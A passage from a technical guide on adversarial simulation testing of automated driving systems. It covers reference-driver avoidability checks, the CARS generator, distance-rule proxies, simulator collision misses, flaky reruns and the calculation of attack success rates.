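Model 2 responds more gradually. Its first risk measure depends on whether the driver could stop if the car ahead braked hard, and its second on whether the cars will soon collide if they keep moving as they are. The first measure alone leads to braking of at most 4 m/s², and the second can raise this to 6 m/s². In the cut-in, the second measure is zero when the gap is above 6.9 m and reaches its maximum of 1 at 5.8 m, the same distance as in the simple calculation. At 10 m, only the first measure applies, and it is at its maximum, so the driver plans to brake at 4 m/s². At 6.25 m, the second measure is 0.6, so the planned braking is 4 + 0.6 × (6 − 4) = 5.2 m/s².

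The annex expects automated systems to avoid some crashes that its human driver models can't, so passing this comparison is a minimum requirement. The models are also a benchmark and don't accurately describe real drivers, who have reacted rather differently in recorded near-crashes.

Newer rules use the same standard but don't tie it to one model. A UN regulation requires fully driverless systems to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). A British proposal for its guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers apply the concept through a reference driver or through rules about behaviour. Under another proposal on the GlobalAutoRegs site, no single approach is presumed better.

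China issued its own standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and is the country's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which drive without constant human supervision under set conditions, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The benchmark is a "qualified and attentive human driver", according to the motoring column 车市新探's *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* ("How safe is automated driving technology?", 2026), which also describes a safety case backed by confirmatory tests. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests.

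A phrase like "qualified and attentive" doesn't specify a reaction time or a braking rate, so someone has to choose them for the replay. In the 8 m cut-in, that choice determines whether the driver would have avoided the crash.

### How CARS finds attributable crashes

The paper that supplies the formula also presents CARS, a generator meant to produce attributable crashes. At every step, CARS scores how threatening each surrounding car is, using distance, speed, heading and similar measurements. The highest-scoring car becomes the adversary, and another car replaces it only after scoring highest for five steps in a row (half a second). The adversary changed in 12–16% of runs.

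A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sequence of driving actions, then controls the chosen car. It first learns from recorded traffic, and reinforcement learning then trains it to cause collisions.

The paper's introduction says that this training optimises for collisions that the tested vehicle should have avoided. The reward does not do so. Leaving out the weights, it is

progress towards the tested vehicle + sideways closeness + sideways closing speed + collision bonus − time penalty.

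The supplement defines the three approach terms in full, and none involves a reference driver. An unavoidable crash receives the same bonus as one that gentle braking would have prevented. The replay checks runs after they finish.

The main experiment used nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The researchers replayed each collision with three reference drivers: Model 2 from the UN regulation, a Japanese model of a careful driver, and a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the source of the blame rules described earlier. They compared CARS with two earlier generators, STRIVE and SafeSim, and with Bezier-CAT, a rule-based method that steers the adversary into the tested vehicle's path.

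| Generator | Collisions | Attributable, UN Model 2 | Attributable, Japanese model | Attributable, RSS | Adversary's time steps beyond physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| STRIVE | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |

The collision totals for the three other generators were calculated from the published percentages and counts of attributable crashes. SafeSim's 44.8% represents 13 attributable crashes out of 29. With so few crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%, but even 62% is well below CARS's share.

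If the reward doesn't favour avoidable crashes, the most likely explanation for the 88.7% attributable share is that the CARS adversary drives gently. Its peak acceleration averaged 2.3 m/s², compared with 6.6 m/s² for SafeSim and 28.9 m/s² for Bezier-CAT, and a car that approaches gradually leaves time to brake. When the researchers tried a simpler version of the diffusion model, which could represent only one typical action at each step instead of a mixture of eight, the attributable share fell to 45.2% and the adversary exceeded the physical limits in 27.4% of time steps.

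A tester could therefore get much of the benefit from any adversary that moves realistically. But nothing in the training would stop a CARS adversary from learning unavoidable attacks if those became the easiest way to earn the bonus. Adding the replay verdict to the reward would address that, but it would require an extra simulation for every collision during training.

The share also depends on the vehicle under test. If that vehicle always did at least as well as the reference driver, none of its crashes would be attributable, and CARS would score 0% however good its scenarios were. The main experiment tested a learned research planner that was not very careful. Of the 362 crashes that the UN driver avoided, 129 were classed as "easy", meaning that driver braked at no more than about 3.4 m/s², and only 26 required close to maximum braking.

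Replacing the planner with each of two others changed the share only slightly, to 87.8% and 86.0%. Both replacements were also diffusion models, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a production system that has automatic emergency braking.

The choice of reference driver mattered more. All three drivers avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none of them avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the collision counts as avoidable depends on which reference driver the tester chooses.

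### A flaw in the replayed speed

The supplement describes 88.7% as a lower bound on the share of avoidable collisions because the UN driver can only brake. A driver who can also steer could avoid every crash that the UN driver avoids, and possibly others.

This holds only if the replayed driver is physically possible, and the published replay formula doesn't guarantee that. It keeps the tested vehicle's original path and calculates the new speed as

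original speed − speed lost through the reference driver's braking.

If the tested vehicle was already braking in the original run, the formula adds the reference driver's deceleration to the tested vehicle's. Suppose the adversary finishes its cut-in 5.5 m ahead, and the tested vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² after 0.75 seconds and crashes. The simple reference driver, braking at 6 m/s² from the same moment, would also crash. But the replayed car brakes at 3.5 + 6 = 9.5 m/s². It needs only 1.3 m of the remaining 1.75 m to match the adversary's speed, so it avoids the crash, and the tested vehicle is blamed for a collision that the reference driver couldn't have prevented.

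The opposite can also happen. If the tested vehicle was speeding up, the reference driver inherits that acceleration and has to brake against it. The paper doesn't report how often the tested vehicle was braking or accelerating, so the size of either effect is unknown. Testers who build their own replay can avoid the problem by simulating the reference driver's speed from the moment it takes over, regardless of what the tested vehicle did next.

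### Where a driver who only brakes falls short

The researchers also ran CARS on two sets of drone recordings without retraining it. Under the UN model, the attributable share was 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at a German roundabout.

Part of the drop at the roundabout may come from the reference driver. In a cut-in, UN Model 2 doesn't brake unless the other car's rear is ahead of the driver's front bumper. A car entering a roundabout from the side may not meet that condition until it is too late to avoid a crash. In that case the reference driver carries on and crashes, and the replay classes the collision as unavoidable, even if a human would have slowed down on seeing the car approach.

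The regulation covers roads that pedestrians and cyclists can't use and where a physical barrier keeps traffic from cutting across, so its model wasn't meant for places like the roundabout. The other two reference drivers also avoided fewer crashes at the roundabout than on nuScenes, with shares of 52.0% and 70.7%, so the encounters there were probably harder as well. But all three reference drivers can only brake, so we can't tell from their agreement how many of these crashes a driver who steered would have avoided.

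Leaving out steering matters on straight roads too. In the earlier example of a stationary car approached at 20 m/s, the simple reference driver travels 15 m before reacting and another 33 m while braking, so it needs 48 m to stop. The one-second swerve needs only 35 m with the same reaction time. If the next lane is free, steering can avoid any crash that begins with the cars between 35 m and 48 m apart, but the replay classifies these crashes as unavoidable.

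A tester who includes steering has to decide when it is acceptable. The UN regulation requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". Swerving into an occupied lane or braking hard in front of a vehicle following closely does not meet that condition. A replay should therefore check for contact with every road user, including those behind the reference driver.

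The reference driver can also err in the opposite direction, because it takes the adversary's position straight from the simulator. If a parked lorry hides the adversary until the last second, the reference driver may brake for a car that no human could have seen, which makes the crash look attributable to the driving system when it isn't. Starting the reaction time only when there is a clear line of sight would correct this.

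CARS also used only vehicles as road users and one active adversary at a time, so its percentages can't be applied to pedestrians or to several cars acting together.

### Rewinding the last two seconds

An earlier approach lets the other road users react. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, simulated an intersection where the tested vehicle drove straight on. The other cars followed learned driving styles for completing their routes without crashing. After each collision, the researchers rewound the simulation by two seconds, changed the tested vehicle's driver and let all the cars drive on.

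One study checked in two stages whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. The researchers first kept the tested planner and tried 100 combinations of three settings that controlled how it braked and how wide an area it watched for other cars. If none prevented the crash, they handed the car to a learned collision-avoidance driver, which considered 30 random actions at each step and took the one with the lowest predicted crash risk.

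Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs. "Similar" and "diverse" describe the set of 50 driving styles used for the other cars.

| Scene | Other cars' styles | Collisions | Avoided with different settings | Avoided only by the other driver | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
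| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Crashes that different settings would have prevented are the most useful to a developer, because those settings are a possible fix. In one such crash, the car ahead stopped suddenly at a corner. The tested vehicle braked, then sped up again and hit it, because the area it monitored was too narrow. A wider area would have prevented the crash, but Nishiyama and colleagues point out that it could also change the planner's behaviour in other situations.

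This first stage labels crashes avoidable more readily than a fixed reference driver would, because the researchers choose settings for each crash afterward, from 100 attempts, and those settings have to work only for that crash. A driver that had to use the same settings everywhere might avoid far fewer crashes. The "unavoidable" label is also weak, because the substitute driver learned to estimate risk from a car that acted at random and may have missed escapes that a better driver would have found.

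Letting the other cars react during the rerun also changes what the verdict means. If the tested vehicle brakes earlier and the crossing car then gives way, the other driver helped avoid the crash. If the adversary's path is fixed, the whole difference comes from the tested vehicle, but the adversary may keep heading for a place that vehicle no longer occupies, when an adversary trained to hit its target would have adjusted. For a security claim, it makes sense to run both versions, because a real attacker can adjust too.

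The length of the rewind needs as much care as the choice of driver. Nishiyama and colleagues chose two seconds based on research into human reaction times. They avoided a longer rewind because the tested vehicle might then have taken a completely different course. In their simulator, the vehicle drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so two seconds was exactly enough to stop from full speed. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to stop, even without a reaction time.

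On a motorway, a two-second rewind would also hide earlier mistakes. If the tested vehicle had followed the car ahead at 5 m for a minute, the substitute driver would take over too close to avoid a crash, and the tested vehicle would not be blamed for tailgating. The replay has to begin before the tested vehicle's first questionable decision.

The check caught one familiar kind of bad scenario. Occasionally a crossing car left its course and drove straight at the tested vehicle, as a poorly constrained adversary would. The researchers had no rule against ramming, but the check classified all the collisions in that group as unavoidable.

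### A distance rule in place of a replay

A replay means another simulation for every crash. Ghazal and colleagues used a cheaper method to judge the collisions found by Teach-to-Crash, their language-model generator. They examined the last two seconds before contact and called the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment,

- the tested vehicle had at least 5 m of space to the side, or
- the clear distance ahead was greater than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, where v is the tested vehicle's own speed.

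The second condition gives the distance needed to stop completely when braking at 6.5 m/s², plus a margin. Ghazal and colleagues call the rule a rough proxy and say they chose its numbers themselves rather than taking them from a standard.

The table shows the average share of collisions that were avoidable under the rule when the simulator's built-in autopilot drove the car. ChatScene is an earlier generator that also uses a language model, and PAFOT is the genetic search mentioned before.

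| Generator | Target speed 60 mph | Target speed 48 mph |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Teach-to-Crash | 39.8% | 80.3% |

Teach-to-Crash ranks first at both speeds, but its results at 60 mph varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points over ten runs. At 48 mph, it leads ChatScene by less than two points. When Ghazal and colleagues replaced the autopilot with a learned driving system at 60 mph, the share for Teach-to-Crash rose to 84.1%. The same generator at the same target speed can look twice as useful when tested on a different driving system. CARS also depends on the tested vehicle in this way.

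The effect of speed is harder to interpret, because the rule itself may cause part of it. The rule requires a clear distance of 57 m at 60 mph (26.8 m/s), but only 37 m at 48 mph. A car that drives into a stationary obstacle without braking is 54 m away two seconds before impact at 60 mph, and 43 m away at 48 mph. The same failure to brake therefore counts as unavoidable at 60 mph and avoidable at 48 mph. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the obstacles in these tests were moving cars and PAFOT's share hardly changed.

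The condition about space to the side does not account for how much time the car has to move. A car meets it if the lane beside it is empty a tenth of a second before impact, even though moving 1.9 m sideways in that time would require an acceleration of 380 m/s².

### Two verdicts on the same cut-in

The distance rule and the replay can disagree about a plain case. Suppose the adversary cuts in 10 m ahead, and the tested vehicle never brakes and hits it two seconds later. There is less than 5 m of space to the side. At 20 m/s, the distance rule requires

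20²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 = 32.3 m.

The tested vehicle never had more than 10 m in those two seconds, so the crash counts as unavoidable under the rule, but the reference driver avoids it with 4.2 m to spare.

The disagreement arises because the distance rule uses the tested vehicle's own speed, which is correct for a stationary obstacle. Here the adversary is moving in the same direction at 15 m/s, so the tested vehicle needs to lose only 5 m/s to stop closing in. Using this closing speed in the formula reduces the required distance to 5²/13 + 1.5 = 3.4 m.

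That is too short, because the rule doesn't allow for reaction time. The next table shows the effect of correcting both points, using the gap at the moment the adversary finishes its lane change.

| Rule | Gap required | Crash from 10 m | Crash from 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver, 6 m/s² after 0.75 s | 5.8 m | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| Distance rule as published | 32.3 m | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
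| Distance rule with closing speed | 3.4 m | Avoidable | Avoidable |
| Distance rule with closing speed and a 0.75 s reaction time | 7.2 m | Avoidable | Unavoidable |

With both corrections, the distance rule agrees with the reference driver in these two cases, and it still needs no second simulation.

The table doesn't show another problem with the published rule, which checks every sampled moment in the last two seconds before contact. In the 4 m cut-in, the cars touch after 0.8 seconds, so the two-second window starts 1.2 seconds before the adversary is in place. If the lane was still empty then, the clear distance was far more than 32 m, and the crash counts as avoidable. The rule could then blame the tested vehicle for this crash, which it couldn't have prevented, as well as excusing it for the one it should have prevented. This depends on how the software measures clear distance while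 another car is changing lanes, which the definition doesn't specify. Measuring only from the moment the adversary enters the lane would fix this.

A corrected distance rule is good enough for sorting thousands of cut-ins, but a crash that will count against the tested vehicle should get a full replay in simulation. Only a simulation can account for curves, changing speeds and cars behind.

In either case, the tester should record both the verdict and the margin. For the cut-in, the margin is the actual gap minus the gap the reference driver needs. A crash after a cut-in at 10 m has a positive margin under the simple driver and both UN models, so under the template's 10 m rule the verdict doesn't depend on which of them the tester uses. The extra runs without that rule will include cut-ins between 5.8 m and 8.8 m, where the verdict does depend on the reference driver. The tester should inspect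 those runs by hand before calling them failures.

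## Testing the criterion and the simulator before trusting them

The cut-in criterion combines a failure event, several rules for the adversary and a verdict from a reference driver, so it is easy to make coding mistakes that a long search could exploit. Four checks can expose these mistakes before the main campaign, and the first doesn't need a simulator.

### Traces with known verdicts

A tester can write a short trace by hand and feed it to the criterion. The table has eight for the cut-in.

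| Trace | What happens | Correct verdict | Mistake that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | After a cut-in 10 m ahead, the gap shrinks to 0.2 m and then grows. | No | Treating a gap under 2 m as contact |
| Late braking | After the same cut-in, the tested vehicle brakes late and hits the adversary at 2.7 m/s. | Yes | Reversing the sign of the gap |
| Side contact | The cars' sides touch while the adversary is still changing lanes. | No, excluded | Not checking that the lane change was complete |
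| Rear-end hit by the adversary | The adversary moves into the lane 10 m behind the tested vehicle and holds 15 m/s. The tested vehicle slows to 10 m/s for traffic, and the adversary runs into it. | No, excluded | Storing the 10 m distance without a sign |
| Justified swerve | A lorry is following 3 m behind. The tested vehicle passes the adversary with two wheels on the shoulder and touches nothing. | No, departure logged | Counting every departure as a failure |
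| Stationary tested vehicle | The tested vehicle never sets off. The adversary pulls in 10 m ahead and drives away. | No, standstill logged | Accepting a negative time to collision |
| Detour over the verge | The adversary overshoots the road edge by 0.4 m and returns. The tested vehicle then hits it as in the late-braking trace. | No, excluded | Checking the road edge only at the moment of contact |
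| Knocked off the road | The same crash as in the late-braking trace, but the impact pushes the adversary off the drivable area. | Yes | Applying the road-edge rule after first contact |

The swerve is justified because the lorry is only 3 m behind. If the tested vehicle brakes to lose 5 m/s and the lorry driver brakes equally hard one second later, the lorry closes 5 m and hits it. In the stationary case, the adversary is pulling away at 15 m/s, so the time to collision is 10/(−15) = −0.67 seconds. Code that looks for any value below 0.5 seconds would report a near-collision.

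A criterion of "any contact" gets three of the eight traces wrong: the side contact, the rear-end hit and the detour. The two traces with the verdict "yes" are essential, because a broken criterion that always returned "no" would get the other six right. Each excluded trace breaks only one rule, because if it broke two, one working rule could hide a fault in the other. Copies that fall just on the other side of a limit are also worth adding. For example, a detour of 0.2 m is within the 0.3 m tolerance, so it should change the verdict to "yes".

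Even a carefully read formula still needs to be run. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether sets of rules in signal temporal logic would keep a player safe and let it finish its task in a simple capture-the-flag game. On average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules they read, so they did worse on faulty rules than on valid ones, which is a problem when the aim is to find mistakes. The game wasn't about driving, but driving rules are hardly easier to read.

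The same traces can test the search objective, which should rank them as a person would. One of the eight checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is that if people agree one drive is better than another, the reward function should score it higher. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published reward functions for driving agents, and most failed the tests in the first three checks. For the cut-in, the search objective should score the late-braking crash above the near miss, and the near miss above a comfortable stop. An objective that uses only impact speed gives the late-braking crash and the detour over the verge the same score, so it doesn't steer the search toward the valid one.

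### A cheap search and a look at its best runs

Hand-written traces cover only the mistakes that the tester thought of, so the tester next runs a search of a few hundred runs and watches the 20 or so with the highest scores. An exploit would push runs to the top of the ranking, but an average over all runs could easily hide it.

Warning signs include the same odd manoeuvre in most of the top runs, contact in the first second, and an adversary doing something no driver would have reason to do. Knox and colleagues advise checking whether the reward explicitly encourages any such pattern. If it does, the tester should fix the rule, add that run as a ninth trace and rerun all the traces.

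Watching runs also helps to find the cause of a genuine failure, which a collision count alone doesn't show. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) ran 1,200 short simulations with Apollo. They extended the most worrying ones and found 11 with bad outcomes, including eight collisions. In one, Apollo turned left into a deer that its perception software had never detected. Apollo didn't collide when a pedestrian of normal height was in the same place, which suggests a problem with unusual shapes.

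Knox and colleagues warn against tuning a reward by trial and error to improve an agent's performance, because the side effects go unexamined. They would use observations from the runs only to measure the outcome better, or to adjust guidance kept separate from the true reward. In an adversarial test, that means changing the success criterion only when it misclassifies a run, and never giving in to the temptation to adjust it until the attack success rate looks impressive.

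### Removing one term at a time

If the objective has several terms, the tester can repeat the low-compute search, switching off one term at a time and keeping the budget, starting scenarios and final success criterion the same. It helps to write down the expected change before each search. For example, without the road-edge term, the criterion should reject more runs because the adversary left the road.

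If removing a term changes nothing, the term may be zero in every run, or another term in larger units may outweigh it. A log of each term's value will show which. Two terms may also measure the same thing, which Knox and colleagues list as a warning sign. For example, gap and time to collision both reward closeness, so removing either may have little effect, but together they can outweigh all the other terms.

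If removing a term increases valid successes, the term conflicts with the rest of the objective. A term that limits the adversary may still be worth keeping, even if some successes are lost. Each version of the objective needs several searches with different random seeds, because one search can easily beat another by luck. Small differences, like those in LD-Scene's off-road rates, may be partly chance.

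Objectives can be compared by the scenarios they produce as well as by the number of successes. Pham and colleagues tried two objectives, one rewarding undetected obstacles and the other rewarding new activity in the perception networks. The first scattered obstacles all around the car, while the second placed most of them to its left. Raising network activity also didn't lead to more undetected obstacles, so it would have been a poor proxy for them.

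### Scoring with a measure the search never saw

A search can improve its own score without improving what the tester cares about, so the last check needs a measure that the search did not use. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), fourteen robotics experts designed rewards for simplified driving tasks. The researchers judged the resulting drives by counting seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping, and deliberately kept these counts out of the reward.

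For a cut-in search guided by the gap between the cars, a suitable measure is the share of crashes that a reference driver would have avoided. Suppose the average smallest gap falls from 12 m in the first batch to 1 m in the last, while the avoidable share falls from 80% to 20%. The objective has improved greatly, but the search now mostly produces cut-ins that happen too late for anyone to respond.

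The measure must not depend on the same doubtful data as the objective. If both take their collisions from the simulator's contact sensor, comparing them won't reveal the sensor's errors. The measure also stops being independent if a tester keeps adjusting the objective until the share of avoidable collisions looks good. It has then become part of the search, and the tester needs a new one.

### Collisions that the simulator misses

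A contact sensor can miss a collision. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) searches for collisions that a simulator fails to report. It starts from scenarios that already contain a crash, such as a car at 20 m/s running into one at 10 m/s, because a missed collision is probably similar to a reported one. Most other searches start from safe scenarios and try to cause a crash.

The tool then changes the crash in small steps, varying the angle at which the car drives into the other road user, the car's speed, and the distance at which it changes course. After each run, it checks whether the three-dimensional boxes around the two road users overlapped by more than a set amount. If they did but the simulator reported no collision, the run counts as a missed collision. The tool stops pursuing a series of changes once too many runs end without a collision.

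Fu and colleagues tested only one simulator, CARLA 0.9.13. The table shows what each method found in 36 hours. The researchers added the same overlap check to DriveFuzz, an earlier tool for testing driving software.

| Method | Missed collisions found |
|---|---|
| Full method | 473, of ten types |
| Same method, starting from safe scenarios | 148 |
| Same method, with random changes | 65 |
| DriveFuzz | 12, of three types |

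The developers confirmed all 473 missed collisions and fixed some of them. Many of the 473 differ only by a small step in angle or speed, so there are fewer separate faults than that. The count also can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary test misses a crash, because the tool was designed to find misses. Overlapping bounding boxes don't prove contact, especially for a bicycle, whose box is mostly empty space.

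Most types were slight grazes, but in one, the car hit a bicycle squarely from behind and sent it flying. With a crossing pedestrian, the detector missed 2.8% of collisions when the car drove straight on and 40.4% at the sharpest angle. This could bias a cut-in test in favour of a vehicle that swerves over one that brakes. A vehicle that brakes too late hits the adversary squarely, while one that swerves too late clips a corner, as in run D, and the simulator may miss that contact.

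Testers can guard against this by calculating contact themselves from the recorded outlines of the cars and watching every run in which their result differs from the simulator's. The calculation also needs positions between frames, because at CARLA's default of 20 frames per second, cars closing at 5 m/s move 25 cm closer each frame. Testers should also stage a few known crashes in the simulator, including a corner hit and a collision with a bicycle, and repeat them after every update. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) mentions a known fault in the collision detection of a later version, CARLA 0.9.15.

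### Different verdicts on repeated runs

Even a correct criterion can give different results when the same test is repeated unchanged. Software testers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random scenarios ten times each in five set-ups and checked up to four requirements, such as keeping a safe distance. Osikowicz and colleagues also used ten runs. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, reran the scenarios behind 658 collisions that eight scenario generators had found with Apollo, nine times each.

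| Study | Simulator and driving software | Results that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, simple built-in controller | 4–16%, depending on the requirement |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 0–6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 0–40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 23–74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, one lane and no traffic | 1% |
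| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 44% (96 of 220 scenarios) |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 0.3% (3 of 1,000) |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo with its own simulator | 28% of collisions failed to recur at least once |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Osikowicz and colleagues count any change in the number of violations, so a scenario with one collision on the first run and two on the second is flaky even though it fails both times. The driving software and scenarios also differ. The rate can vary even within one project. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1% and 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on what counted as a failure.

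In the Apollo study, each of nine rounds of reruns reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, and 72% of the collisions recurred in all nine. If every collision had the same 88% chance of recurring, only about 32% would have done so (0.88⁹). Most of the collisions therefore recur very reliably, while a minority recur much less often. In one of the paper's examples, Apollo turned left from a lane meant for going straight and cut off a waiting car, but it collided in only 4 of 20 runs.

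The attack itself sometimes changes between repetitions of the same scenario. One of the flakiest CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues examined was a motorway cut-in, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the adversary accelerated past the tested vehicle before moving over, and the severe crash stopped the tested vehicle. In another, the adversary moved over while still behind, and the tested vehicle recovered from a lighter collision. The tester therefore has to check on every repetition that the adversary followed its rules.

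Discarding flaky tests is the simplest response, and the 2022 test-selection study did so, but this could hide real defects. When Amini and colleagues watched repeated runs of 40 flaky tests, only one showed something physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared and left the car with no ground under it. The others showed unstable control or ordinary variations, such as a car that hit another vehicle on some runs and missed it on others.

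### How many repetitions a verdict needs

The answer depends on the scenario's true crash rate and on what the verdict is meant to show. The table assumes that the runs are independent.

| True share of runs that crash | Chance of no crash in one run | Chance of no crash in ten runs | Chance of at least eight crashes in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | almost 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
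| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 10% | almost 0 | 93% |

The cut-in template discards crashes that don't recur on a second run. That is too strict for finding defects, because it would discard Apollo's left-turn crash four times out of five. If the tester instead ran the scenario ten more times and required only one valid crash, they would lose it only 11% of the time. If the claim is that the vehicle fails reliably, a better rule is to require at least eight valid crashes in ten reruns. The original run shouldn't count towards either total, because the search selected the scenario because it crashed in that run. Ten reruns still leave a wide confidence interval around the crash share.

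Rerunning only the scenarios that failed saves a lot of time. For the 129 failures that Sorokin and colleagues found per session, ten reruns each at 28 seconds a run would take about ten hours, compared with 25 hours for all 320 scenarios. But scenarios that happened to pass the first time are never retested. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests that broke the distance requirement when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each ten times and counted a test if it failed in any run. A comparison between two attacks must therefore use the same number of runs and the same rule for counting failures.

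Their figures for CARLA's simple controller are harder to believe. They include 645 failures of the distance requirement with ten runs per test and none with one run per test, yet only 66 of 1,000 tests had mixed verdicts. If these figures come from comparable tests, hundreds of tests must have failed all ten runs, and a single run of each should have caught them.

Before the main campaign, Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to see how repeatable the set-up is. This takes 25 hours at five minutes a run. If one scenario produces seven different outcomes in ten runs, they would increase the number of runs to at least 14.

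Some of the variation is avoidable. In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios began to diverge within the first three sensor readings, so the first thing to examine is how the simulator sets up the scene. In Apollo, the planning software gives the same output for the same input, but messages from other parts of the system reach it at slightly different times. Huai and colleagues recorded those messages and replayed them to the planner alone, which reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions. Replay is useful for checking a repair, but it is no longer a closed-loop test and can't show whether the repaired car would crash in some other way.

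Shortening a scenario may also make its failure more consistent. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) cut failing tests for lifts and robots down to the parts needed to cause the failure, and the shorter tests often failed more consistently than the originals. They didn't test road vehicles. A shortened cut-in, like a replay, must still include the tested vehicle's first mistake.

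Testers can also check a result by running the same test in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) prioritizes tests that have the same outcome in two simulators, on the reasoning that these are less likely to be flaky. Agreement on a crash is reassuring, but if neither simulator reports one, the tester still has to calculate from the recorded positions whether contact occurred, because both collision detectors may have missed the same graze.

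## Counting successes and reporting them

Once every run has a verdict, a tester usually condenses the results into one number:

attack success rate = runs that meet the success criterion / eligible runs.

Suppose a tester runs 200 traffic scenarios once without an attack and once with it, and counts any collision of the tested vehicle as a failure. The vehicle crashes in 20 scenarios without the attack and in 74 with it, including 18 of the original 20. In 14 of the other 56 crashes, the adversary had left the road. A reference driver would have avoided 30 of the remaining 42.

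| What counts as a success | Successes | Eligible runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash under attack | 74 | 200 | 37% |
| A crash in a scenario that the vehicle passed without the attack | 56 | 180 | 31% |
| The same, with the adversary on the road | 42 | 180 | 23% |
| The same, and a reference driver would have avoided it | 30 | 180 | 17% |

Every row uses the same vehicle, attack and recordings. A security analyst could reasonably report 23%, because an attacker need not leave the victim any way to escape. Evidence submitted for approval would need to use the 17% figure.

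### Baseline failures and invalid attacks

The 18 repeated crashes aren't evidence that the attack works, since the vehicle crashes in those scenarios without the attack too. Excluding all 20 baseline failures corrects both the numerator and the denominator. A tester can also subtract the totals, which gives 74 − 20 = 54 extra crashes, or 27 percentage points. This is two fewer than the 56 new crashes because in two scenarios the vehicle crashed without the attack but not with it.

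*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulates attacks on the messages that connected vehicles send each other. It reports total collisions and their change from the case without an attack. It also counts collisions in which at least one car was following a command based on an attacked message at the moment of impact. This second count links individual crashes to the attack, but it can include crashes that would have happened anyway. It also misses crashes in which a car brakes because of a false message and is hit just after the command ends.

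The baseline matters less for a vehicle that rarely crashes without an attack. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a paper on attacking learned driving policies, lists the collision rate without an attack in a separate row. That rate is at most 2%, compared with 10% in the example.

A single baseline run can miss failures that occur only sometimes. Suppose 40 of the 200 scenarios have a 20% chance of a crash with or without the attack. On average, 32 of them pass the baseline run, and about six of those then crash in the attacked run. The tester would wrongly attribute those crashes to the attack. Running the baseline several times per scenario would expose most of these unreliable scenarios.

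The table counts the 14 crashes with the adversary off the road as failed attacks, which keeps those runs in the denominator. A tester could instead exclude them on the grounds that they didn't properly test the vehicle, but must then also exclude the runs in which the adversary left the road and there was no crash. If there were ten of those, the success rate would be 42 of 156, or 27%.

The 23% is how often the attack method produces a valid crash, and the 27% is how often the vehicle crashes when the adversary stays on the road. Removing only the 14 crashes gives 42 of 166, or 25%, which measures neither, because it excludes the off-road runs that ended in a crash and keeps the other off-road runs.

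Published rates vary in the same way. Wang, Xiong and colleagues divide by all test scenarios and count a "target collision or safety-critical event", so a success need not be a crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* reports avoidable collisions as a share of all collisions. In the example, that share would be 30 of 42, or 71%.

An eligible run must also contain the attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* checks this using records of attacks that took place, rather than the list of vehicles assigned to attack.

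### Attempts and search budget

An attack that gets several tries per scenario scores higher without being any better. If each try works with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries works is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40%. A tester who makes ten attempts per scenario could truthfully report either that 5% of the attempts succeeded or that the attack succeeded in 40% of the scenarios.

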